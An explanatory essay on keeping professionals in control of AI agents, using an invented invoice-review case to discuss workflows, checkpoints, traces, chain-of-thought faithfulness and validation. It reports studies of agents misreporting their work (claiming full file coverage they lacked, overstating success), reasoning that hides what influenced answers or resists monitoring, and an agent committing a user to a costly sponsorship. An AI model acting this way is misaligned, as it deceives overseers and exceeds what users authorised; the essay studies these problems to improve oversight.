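# Human control over AI agents in professions that must account for each step

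## Agents, fixed workflows and the points where a person can intervene

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses each action towards a goal after seeing the result of the last one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The text it produces can include instructions to other software, such as to open a file, search a database or send a message. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) lists products now on offer, including finance agents that reconcile accounts and process invoices, and legal agents that read thousands of pages and flag risks.

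Accountants, auditors, lawyers and doctors answer personally for their work. Someone who signs off a set of accounts may have to explain any entry in it, perhaps months later, to a client or a regulator. If software chose the steps, the person who signs needs to be able to see why it chose them and to intervene while that can still help. How well they can do either depends on how the software works and on the stage at which they are involved.

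### The loop inside an agent

The usual design descends from ReAct. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes ReAct as a method that alternated written reasoning with actions and observations of their results. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes one turn of the loop in detail. Software around the model keeps a record of the user's request and what has happened since, and passes it to the model. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the work, or a request to use one or more tools, such as a search or a calculation. The software runs the tools, adds their output to the record and passes the longer record back to the model.

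*GraphFlow* (2026) puts the same thing in standard notation. At turn t the agent receives an observation oₜ of the outside world and holds a memory mₜ. A rule π, which engineers call the policy, picks the action:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ)

The memory then takes in what has just happened:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The second equation matters for human control because anything that enters the memory at one turn, including a mistake, can influence every later choice.

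*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment (the files, websites and systems the agent can reach) and the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under). A rule that the agent must never submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation is part of the harness. Two products that use the same model can therefore give a person very different amounts of control, and whether an agent stops to ask a professional before acting depends mostly on the software around the model.

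### Two hundred invoices

An invented case shows what this looks like in an office. An accounts team asks an agent to review 200 supplier invoices, put right what is wrong and pay what is due. Nobody tells it how. It settles on seven steps:

1. Find the tax and approval rules.
2. Extract the figures from the invoices.
3. Match the figures to the contracts.
4. Decide which differences are errors.
5. Correct the ledger.
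6. Write to the suppliers.
7. Release the payments.

In step 1 the agent searches the team's shared drive, finds two versions of the tax guidance and takes the older one, which contains a rule that no longer applies. The document opens and the text is legible, so there is no visible error, and the agent moves on to the figures. By step 4, a supplier who charged the correct tax can appear to have made a mistake.

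In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to use agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists reliance on outdated policies among the common failures that human overseers should learn to recognise.

### Fixed workflows and the forms in between

The team could instead have used a fixed workflow, which is a sequence of steps that people write in advance. A model may carry out some of the steps, but it does not choose them. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 engineering guide from Anthropic, similarly distinguishes workflows, in which the model follows code paths a developer wrote, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Bulycheva and Schmedders compare the workflow to a recipe and the agent to a chef who improvises.

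Their example is contract review at a law firm. An agent told to read a contract and draft a memo on its risks decides which sections to read and when to look for precedents. In the workflow version, ordinary code first identifies the type of contract, the parties and the governing law. Separate model calls then extract clauses such as termination and liability caps. Rules, with a further model call where necessary, compare the clauses with the firm's policy. A model drafts a summary, which a lawyer edits and signs off. Bulycheva works for a software vendor, and the article openly favours workflows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also favours them for any task whose structure is known beforehand. The contrast between the two designs holds regardless of which one a reader prefers.

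If the accounts team had used a fixed workflow, someone would have had to write down where the tax rule comes from before the first invoice. That person could also have pointed to the wrong document, but a person would have made the choice, and a colleague would have known where to look for it.

According to IMDA, most agent systems in enterprises combine deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, with some autonomy. These systems differ in what people decide beforehand and what they leave to the model.

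Near the fixed end, Anthropic describes chains in which an automatic check, or gate, inspects the output of one model call before the next begins. It also describes routing, in which a model sorts each case into one of several prewritten branches. The boundary between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest, because Anthropic also classes as a workflow a design in which a central model divides up the task as it goes and hands the parts to other models, even though nobody wrote those parts down in advance.

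In GraphFlow, the agent drafts or edits a workflow diagram, and a separate program executes it. During the run, the model chooses the next step only where a box in the diagram tells it to. An accountant could read the diagram beforehand and expect the run to follow it.

*COVENANT* (2026) lets the agent choose what to do at every turn, but only within a written workflow. The workflow may prescribe the order of steps, the conditions for each branch and limits on what the agent may do. It defines which sequences of actions and results are permitted, and a run complies if its sequence is one of them. This guarantee is useful but limited. For example, a workflow that requires the agent to "find the tax rule before extracting figures" permits a run that finds the wrong tax rule.

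In systems closer to agents than to fixed workflows, people specify how the job starts and ends and leave the steps in between to the agent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) proposes a reusable specification with five parts: a trigger that starts the work, a goal, the agent's own phase of execution, a check on the result, and a stopping rule that ends the work in a named state such as success, blocked or exhausted.

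### What there is to review

For someone who has to account for the work, a step is a part of it that a person could judge right or wrong by itself. Engineers often use the word for something much smaller. In *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025), a step is a single call to the model, with the context it received, its reasoning, the action it took and the observation that came back. Extracting the figures from 200 invoices is one step in the first sense and could be several hundred in the second.

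The difference makes published counts hard to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The ten steps are probably model calls, and the invoice agent might not get past its first few files in that many, so these figures may not indicate close supervision.

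A plan is the list of intended steps that the user sees before work begins. A trace is a record that shows the user what the agent did, what it saw and the reasons it gave. The first line of the invoice agent's plan would be something like "find the tax and approval rules", and no accountant would object to it, but only the trace would show which file the agent opened.

Picking that file was an assumption, meaning a choice that the agent made because the instructions left it open and that affects the result. In an example from Anthropic, Claude is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as above the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, and it might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming. The invoice case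 is harder because the old tax rule triggered no flag that would have exposed the gap in what the agent knew.

A checkpoint is a point at which the work waits until a person has reviewed it. A checkpoint can cover a long stretch of work, while an approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse a single action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that people specify in advance for particular actions from reviews that the system requests while running, for instance because its behaviour looks unusual or its costs are mounting. Opening an old file is neither unusual nor expensive, so a review requested by the system would probably not have caught the tax rule.

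IMDA recommends that organisations enforce human approval in the system around the agent where they can, because an agent may bypass or lose track of an instruction that exists only in its prompt.

### Three roles for a person

A person can approve an agent's actions before they happen, watch with the power to intervene, or check only the finished result. The first two differ when the person is away. If an accountant overseeing an agent's payments goes to lunch, the payments wait if they need approval but go out if the accountant was only watching.

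Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build their definitions on this difference. The process cannot produce an effective output without the approver's contribution, commonly called "human in the loop". With a watcher, or "human on the loop", the process produces outputs by default, and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux argue that these spatial terms hide a difference in kind. On an older scale of levels of automation, acting once a human approves and acting unless a human vetoes in time are just one level apart.

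Checking a finished result can be either of two tasks, which Baum and Laux separate by asking whether the person can still intervene before the output takes effect. If payments are due to go out on Monday, an accountant who reads the corrected ledger on the Friday before can still stop them. One who reads it after the payments have gone out can only change how the agent handles the next batch, though the documents might be identical in both cases.

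Writers disagree about which of these roles counts as "oversight". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats approval before an action, review after it and escalation on a risk signal as common patterns of human oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term, in its legal sense, for the corrective role, and only where the person is prepared and able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them and adds that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. The dispute is partly about words, but professionals need effective oversight, in which the person can notice a problem, judge it and change what happens. The position of a gate or switch in the workflow is not enough to guarantee this.

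One person often holds several roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car whose driver must confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and can adjust the emergency braking settings only beforehand, because the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct. The overlap goes further with office agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents that ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. An accountant who wants the invoices finished by Friday, for example, must also decide whether to hold them up.

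Engineers studied these roles in plants and aircraft long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial process control with examples from the flight deck, observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. The US National Research Council published a workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984). Supervisory control is the engineering term for the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, which would also describe the accounts team's work well enough.

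### Four places to act

In the invoice case, a person could intervene before the work, during it, before an irreversible action, or afterwards. An action is reversible if someone can fully remove its effects with acceptable effort and expense.

| Place | What the person can look at | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | The goal, the plan, the agent's permissions | Everything, including which tax guidance applies |
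| During steps 1 to 5 | The trace so far and the assumptions in it | The current step and all later ones |
| Before step 6, and again before step 7 | The corrected ledger, the draft letters, the payment list | Whether letters and payments go out; the ledger entries need reversing |
| After step 7 | The finished ledger, the sent letters, the bank record | The ledger; the rest depends partly on the suppliers |

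Before the work starts, a person can approve a plan or set limits, such as a ceiling on payments or a list of documents that the agent may treat as authoritative. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and treat it as separate from watching, since the person decides which actions are permitted and then need not be present. It would have been the easiest way to prevent the problem with the outdated rule, provided that someone on the team had foreseen that the tax guidance could go wrong.

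During the work, the person can redirect the agent by changing its goal, plan or next step without restarting the task. This is difficult because, as IMDA warns, agents make decisions too quickly for oversight to detect and prevent every unauthorised action in real time. The use of a wrong tax rule is even harder to spot than an unauthorised action, because the agent was authorised to open the file.

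It is easy to put the third checkpoint too late. A team in a hurry might set only the obvious one, before money leaves the bank at step 7. But IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications as well as making payments, and by step 7 the agent has already written to suppliers about errors they did not make.

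## What it means to understand a step

Suppose the accounts team does put a checkpoint before step 6, while the suppliers have still heard nothing. The accountant who reviews the work there has to decide whether the differences in the ledger are really errors, and that depends on the tax rule the agent picked up in step 1. She needs to understand step 1, which could mean any of four things:

- she can see what the agent did;
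- she can read why it did so;
- she can run the step again and get the same result;
- she can check the result against evidence that did not come from the agent.

People use "transparency" for all four, so they can easily ask for one and get another. With the outdated tax rule, the accountant could see the step, read a sensible reason for it and repeat it successfully, and still send the letters.

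### Seeing what was done

An accountant who looks at step 1 sees that the agent searched the shared drive, got two results and opened one file. None of this looks wrong to her. She would become suspicious only if she noticed the second, newer file and realised that it mattered. If the record contained only the line "opened tax guidance", she could not learn from it that the second file existed.

Who wrote the record also matters. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that a coding agent leaves behind: the plan it states, the report it writes at the end, and the log of its actions. Only the log is independent of the agent's account, because the software around the model keeps it automatically. Across 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, the final report referred to about one logged action in eleven.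 The researchers also gave a language model the report alone and asked it to reconstruct which kinds of action the agent had taken, and it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

A summary should leave things out, so covering only one action in eleven is not necessarily a fault. But the share was about the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent, so a fuller report was no sign of better work. Reports also came to resemble the original plan more closely as the agent's actions departed from it. This is a problem for an accountant who approved the plan, because the report may look most like what she agreed to when the agent did something else. The researchers also tried to count false claims, but they drew no conclusion from the count because the model they used as a judge accepted 66 of 99 claims, while a human reader accepted 36.

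Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on false claims in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their tasks resemble invoice review more closely than most coding work does. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a team's list of pending work or the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. They then checked the transcripts, counting a file as opened if a single line found only in that file had reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although each set was small enough for the model to take in all at once. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

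Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. The shares of honest and misleading reports depend on the judgement of the language model that classified them, but the coverage figures come directly from the transcripts. An accountant who reads "all 200 invoices checked" would do well to ask for the log's count of files opened.

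Sometimes an agent describes its action accurately but misstates what the action achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 69.3% of the false claims it collected as overstatements of success. In one case, the agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The agent had changed the limit, but the user's screen still requested 100 results. Users also notice plain misstatements. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts failures reported by users, found that 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating what it had done. People tend to post about failures that annoyed them, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents misreport.

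Even a complete log depends on what the agent's tools return. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920. Another tool's output indicated that it had searched the full text, although it had stopped at the millionth character. An accurate trace of these searches would mislead its reader just as the tools' output misled the agent. If the search in step 1 had returned only its top result, the newer tax guidance would not appear in the trace.

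### Being told why

The agent might give this reason for opening the older file: "This document sets out the tax rules for supplier invoices." The reason is sensible and true, but it applies equally to the newer file, so it does not explain the choice. The accountant cannot tell whether the agent chose the older file because it came first in the search results, because its name was closer to the search terms, or for some other reason.

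Many models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and agents often add explanations to the trace as they go. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts this in terms of a prompt P, written reasoning C and answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through what the model wrote:

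P → C → A

Unfaithful reasoning also has a shortcut, P → A, so the written reasoning may look plausible, and even match the answer well, without having produced it. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

Another common test is to add a hint to the prompt, such as that an expert favours answer B, and check whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Office work also contains many accidental hints, such as a file name that ends in "FINAL". An agent influenced by that name might well explain its choice by the file's contents instead.

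A model's stated reasons may not match what influenced its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that developers train reasoning models by rewarding chains of thought that end in correct answers. A chain of thought can earn that reward even if it omits some of what influenced the answer or includes passages that had no influence.

Du and colleagues measured the influence of individual pieces of reasoning. Let s be the text so far and a the next piece. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches the answer it eventually gave, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model has added a. The importance of the piece, which they call its advantage, is the difference:

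A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They estimated these probabilities by letting the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks read much alike. Other language models, asked to pick out the influential passages from the text, did better than a simple baseline but much worse than the measurements would have allowed. The reasoning came from small models working on mathematics, so the exact figures may not apply to a large commercial agent.

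People struggle with a similar task. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning of two models on simple arithmetic problems. For a given sentence, participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a rather strange question to ask a reader, because the influential sentence may be one an accountant doesn't need to know about, such as "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" in the paper's own illustration. Still, the result is a reason not to read a trace the way most professionals would, as an argument in which each line supports the next.

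Stated reasons still have some value. Du and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Matching 200 invoices to contracts probably requires written reasoning, so that reasoning is worth reading. The invoice job went wrong at the choice between two files, which doesn't require written reasoning.

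Professionals also cannot count on newer models' reasoning being easier to read. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that auditing would need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending its design until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

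The accountant can still check the agent's stated reason, even if something else caused the choice. For example, "I used the 2023 guidance because it covers supplier invoices" is useful because it names a document and a year that she can look up.

### Repeating the step

Running step 1 again might be a bad test for this mistake. If the agent picks the older file again, the accountant gets the same wrong rule twice and may feel reassured. She learns more if the agent picks the newer file the second time, because the difference shows that the agent is choosing between files, which she couldn't tell from the first run.

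What she compares also matters. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial cases, with three or eight runs of each case. On a task investigating faulty data, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. A different order may be harmless, since two lookups can often be done in either order, but on 44% of cases the agent did not use the same set of tools each time.

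One of those cases was a trade recorded with a negative price. The agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it also called the tool for escalating the problem to a person in only one of them. Anyone who compared only the decisions would have seen perfect agreement. On a compliance task, by contrast, another model went through the same sequence of tools on three cases but came to different decisions. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but evaluators would still need to measure the consistency of decisions and of steps separately.

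Claims of repeatability also mean little without the number of attempts. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The probability that k independent runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is no less reliable in the second case. It has just had more opportunities to differ.

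For people who answer for their work, the more practical use of repetition is to reconstruct a step long after it happened. Khatchadourian separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools return saved or otherwise fixed responses. If someone later deletes the old guidance from the accounts team's shared drive, a live rerun will find only the new file, and nobody will be able to reproduce the ledger entries that a regulator is asking about. The team would need to keep a copy of the document as the agent read it, not just a link to the shared drive.

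### Checking against independent evidence

The accountant could catch the outdated rule by looking up the current one on the tax authority's website or asking a colleague who specialises in tax. That might take a couple of minutes, but it requires evidence from outside the agent's own work. If she compares the corrected ledger with the guidance the agent used, everything will match, because the agent applied the outdated rule correctly.

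Jeffries tested the difference between checking whether an answer is supported by its source and checking whether it is correct. He gave other models 46 false answers that agents had written after reading incomplete search output. When these verifiers saw only that output, they accepted 96% of the answers if asked whether the output supported them and 98% if asked whether they were correct. When the verifiers also had the missing facts, they accepted 61% if asked about support and none if asked about correctness. The verifiers were models and the answers were a small selection, but an accountant who checks a ledger against the agent's own source is in much the same position as a verifier who sees only the search output.

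Doctors seem to want this kind of check even without any particular doubt. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), almost all the physicians said they would keep consulting other physicians about an AI tool's recommendation, including when they agreed with it, and would record the advice in their notes. They could then justify the decision by accepted professional standards without having to explain the tool.

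*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a way to build the check into accounting work. The accountant writes down her own estimate before she sees the model's output, which comes with links to its sources. She then notes any evidence that only she or only the model consulted and where her reasoning differs, and signs a conclusion that need not follow the model's. A separate measure of quality would be needed to tell whether this improves decisions. It would make no sense to do this for all 200 invoices, because the team would be doing the job twice. But it would take little time for the tax rule, on which all the invoices depend. The accountant would write down which rule she thinks applies, then look at which one the agent used.

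### How large a step should be

Independent checks take time, so the accountant has to know which steps to check. The choice of tax guidance would be one line among hundreds in the full record of the invoice job, and a summary as short as the seven-step plan would leave it out.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem, each with 12 participants. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and were somewhat familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser.

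In the first study, participants ran three everyday tasks at once and followed them through the system's normal trace of action descriptions, summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, person and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna appetiser recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one of them because they happened to be watching at the time.

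These are the same kind of mistake as the one with the tax file. Participants complained that the trace was wordy and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter ways to present finished work. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation version was a short text with links to screenshots. The third version listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The table gives their results for the answers that were wrong.

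| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the flowchart and the list differ by only six judgements. Each presentation also came with its own tasks, some of which may have been easier. The list also took the longest.

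The participants' explanations show that people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the invoice job would invite the same response, because a competent person would also find the rules, extract the figures and match them to the contracts. Participants still wanted to see the process, though. They went back to the full trace eight times when they had the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

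For the third study the researchers therefore linked the list to the trace, so that clicking an assumption led to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. With the new interface, the average time to identify an error fell from 271 to 230 seconds, and overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the answer with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, at 4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

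The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface, though they found errors faster with the interface. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent's own trace reported it as completed, even if that was wrong.

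These studies are too small to settle much. The confidence interval for the time saved in the third study includes zero. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results more similar. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, and automatically generated lists could be worse. Technology employees checking aquarium prices had no client or regulator to answer to, and might have been more careful if they had. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed. Newer agents would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but the studies are about whether people notice the ones that remain.

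Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that helping people move between an overview and the details is better than looking for one ideal level of detail. One reasonable way to divide professional work into steps is to give a separate entry to any choice that a competent colleague might have made differently. "Extract the figures from the invoices" can then stay a single step for 197 clean invoices, while three with illegible totals get their own entries. "Find the tax and approval rules" also stays a single step, but it must show the choice between two versions of the guidance.

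### Professionals checking their own kind of work

An accountant might do better with a ledger than a software employee does with someone else's shopping. The closest evidence is from medicine and is mixed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Expertise helped but was not enough to prevent the decline. However, the radiologists saw only a suggested category, with no trace to examine, so the experiment measures how much a wrong answer influences people more than how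 well they can review steps.

Doctors did better at catching an invented fact in a document. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians worked from AI-written drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This result covers only one error, of a kind that is visible on the page.

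Missing information is harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that a reader checking for omissions has to notice something that is not there. Human checking can work very well on some kinds of error, though. The same review reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Expert review may work less well when somebody has already labelled the errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of notes written by AI scribes, had an independent clinician review 16 alleged errors. Four were foils that an earlier panel had refused to count as errors, but the clinician accepted all 16. With only one rater, the study could not establish whether nearly all the alleged errors were real or whether clinicians tend to accept whatever a system flags.

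A tax specialist might recognise an old rate on sight, as the physicians recognised a splint that nobody had applied. But an accountant who did not know that the rule had changed would have to notice that the new one was missing, as with the omissions.

### What a useful record shows

For step 1, a useful record could be quite short. If the two versions of the guidance dated from 2023 and 2026, it might look like this:

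| Entry | Step 1 of the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Source used | Tax guidance, 2023 version: link to the passage, saved copy of the file |
| Assumption | The 2023 version applies to these invoices |
| Found but not opened | Tax guidance, 2026 version |
| Where the agent searched | The team's shared drive; 2 of 2 results shown |
| Looked for and not found | Any statement of how long the 2023 version remains valid |
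| Not searched | The tax authority's website |

Only the top two rows describe what the agent did in the usual sense. The other four are probably more likely to make an accountant stop. Participants in the second of the Grunde-McLaughlin studies asked for this sort of information, and one ranked the list of requirements and assumptions above the other formats because it showed what the agent could not find. This participant thought the other formats conveyed more confidence than the work justified. In the third study, the researchers therefore marked each requirement as completed, contradicted or unknown. Contradicted and unknown requirements call for different responses. If a contract contradicts an invoice, someone has to resolve the difference, but if the agent never found the contract, someone has to look for it.

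"Not found" needs more detail, because it can mean that a complete search returned nothing, that the search stopped early, or that the tool failed. Khatchadourian makes a related point about stored records, which should distinguish missing data from a result that really was empty. Jeffries tested the effect of including a tool's limits in its output, such as a note that it is showing the first 20 of 4,772 documents. Agents' unsupported claims fell by 62 to 92 percentage points for three of the four kinds of error he studied. The improved wording sometimes included instructions as well as facts, so the facts may not account for the whole drop. Clearer labels made almost no difference to the fourth kind, in which agents confused two sets of identification numbers.

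The record should also make clear which entries come from the log and which the agent wrote. Software can list searches, results and opened files without relying on the agent's account. Assumptions are harder to list because somebody has to recognise that there was a choice. Two participants in the third study suspected that a short list of assumptions meant an incomplete one. An agent that used the 2023 guidance without weighing the alternative may never list that choice as an assumption, but the log would still show that the search returned a newer file the agent did not open.

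## Why some professions may refuse software that chooses its own steps

Even with a record like that, the accountant might decide that she would rather not use the agent. Her reasoning could go like this:

1. She answers personally for the work.
2. To answer for it, she must be able to show how she arrived at the result.
3. Nobody fixes an agent's method in advance, and it may differ from one run to the next.
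4. Checking that method may cost as much as doing the work.
5. So she should refuse the agent, or accept software only if people have set its steps beforehand.

Under this conclusion, she could either have the team do the invoices by hand or insist on a fixed workflow, which may still include a model. Each premise is at least partly true, but each also fits poorly with some things professionals already do.

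### Answering for someone else's choices

Steps chosen by agents have already cost people money. *Acting with AI* (2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By morning the agent had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. An accountant whose agent made a similar commitment could lose her licence in addition to the money.

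Professionals often answer for other people's choices. A senior accountant signs off work by trainees who decide for themselves how to do it, and two trainees given the same 200 invoices would probably work in different ways. If an unpredictable method were reason enough to refuse an agent, it would also be reason enough to refuse trainees.

The comparison with a trainee is good up to a point. She can ask a trainee what happened, and the trainee has a career to protect. She has also seen many trainees make mistakes and knows roughly where to look for them, but an agent's mistakes are less familiar. It might match 200 invoices to their contracts correctly but use the older of two tax files without telling her. It also works much faster than a trainee, so she has less time to notice mistakes. These are reasons to supervise an agent more closely than a trainee, at least at first, but they do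 not show that she should refuse to use it.

Being responsible for the work does not make an accountant's way of doing it more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* treats the human signature as a constraint on system design and leaves whether human-led work is better to be tested by experiment.

### Relying on instruments nobody at the bedside can explain

A doctor who acts on a blood test usually cannot explain how the analyser produced the reading, and nobody expects her to. She relies on the laboratory, which has validated the machine by testing it on samples with known values. So "showing how she arrived at the result" could mean showing that she had good grounds to rely on it, which validation provides for an instrument, but it cannot mean explaining every mechanism involved.

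It is less clear that anyone can validate an agent in the same way. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) reports on a discussion among specialists who examine tissue from preclinical studies to help judge whether a drug is safe. The participants considered validation essential for any AI tool in regulated work, including evidence that the tool retrieves data consistently and accurately. An agent may search different folders each time, so the tests would have to cover a much wider range of situations than they do for an analyser, which does the same narrow thing to every sample.

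Lawyers already use technology-assisted review, in which a program sorts a fixed set of documents into those that are relevant to a case and those that are not. They can test the program by measuring its recall (the share of relevant documents it found) and its precision (the share of its selections that were relevant). By contrast, Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that each AI-written legal document is a particular piece of writing, so statistical methods do not apply and a judgement about one draft does not carry over to others.

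That seems too strong. Williams also calls for shared error metrics and benchmarks for legal AI, which would be of little use if a lawyer could learn nothing from a tool's performance on past documents about how it would handle the next one. A more modest version of his point is that the tests have to resemble the work closely, which is expensive when the work is varied.

A profession could validate some of an agent's steps and not others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* distinguishes work that someone can check by tracing or recalculating it, because the criteria are settled, from work that requires choosing between defensible assumptions. Extracting totals from invoices can be checked this way, but deciding whether a source is credible requires judgement, even though it happens while the agent is still gathering data. On this view, an accountant could treat the extraction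 tool as an instrument and choose the tax guidance herself.

The line can be hard to draw. Two people who applied the scheme to 20 invented cases agreed on the kind of work in 18, but both assigned the case clearly to one side or the other in only 12. The proposal describes its division of labour as a set of untested hypotheses.

### Runs that differ, and the records they leave

Variation between runs matters most when it changes the result. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a professor of medicine who asked a group of agents which clinical trials a particular patient could join: "Sometimes it says four trials, sometimes zero." The patient could miss a trial because the agents returned "zero" that day, and her doctor would struggle to justify that to her.

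If only the method varies between runs, the problem is smaller, because the accountant has to explain only the run that produced her ledger. Software may even have an advantage here, because an agent's log could show which of two files it opened on a particular afternoon, while few accountants could remember that about their own work six months later.

According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), the tools that companies use to monitor agents do not establish who was responsible for an action or protect the record against later changes. Existing technology can reveal such changes by storing in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. *Auditable Agents* mentions a system that does this for building and deploying a model, but not for the actions that an agent takes with it.

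Responsibility may be harder to record. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) explains that agents in large companies usually run with the permissions of the employee who created them. If a colleague built the invoice agent and the accountant started the run, the log might show the colleague's name against every action. The accountant can reasonably refuse such an agent, but her objection would be to the record, which a supplier could fix.

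### What a check is worth

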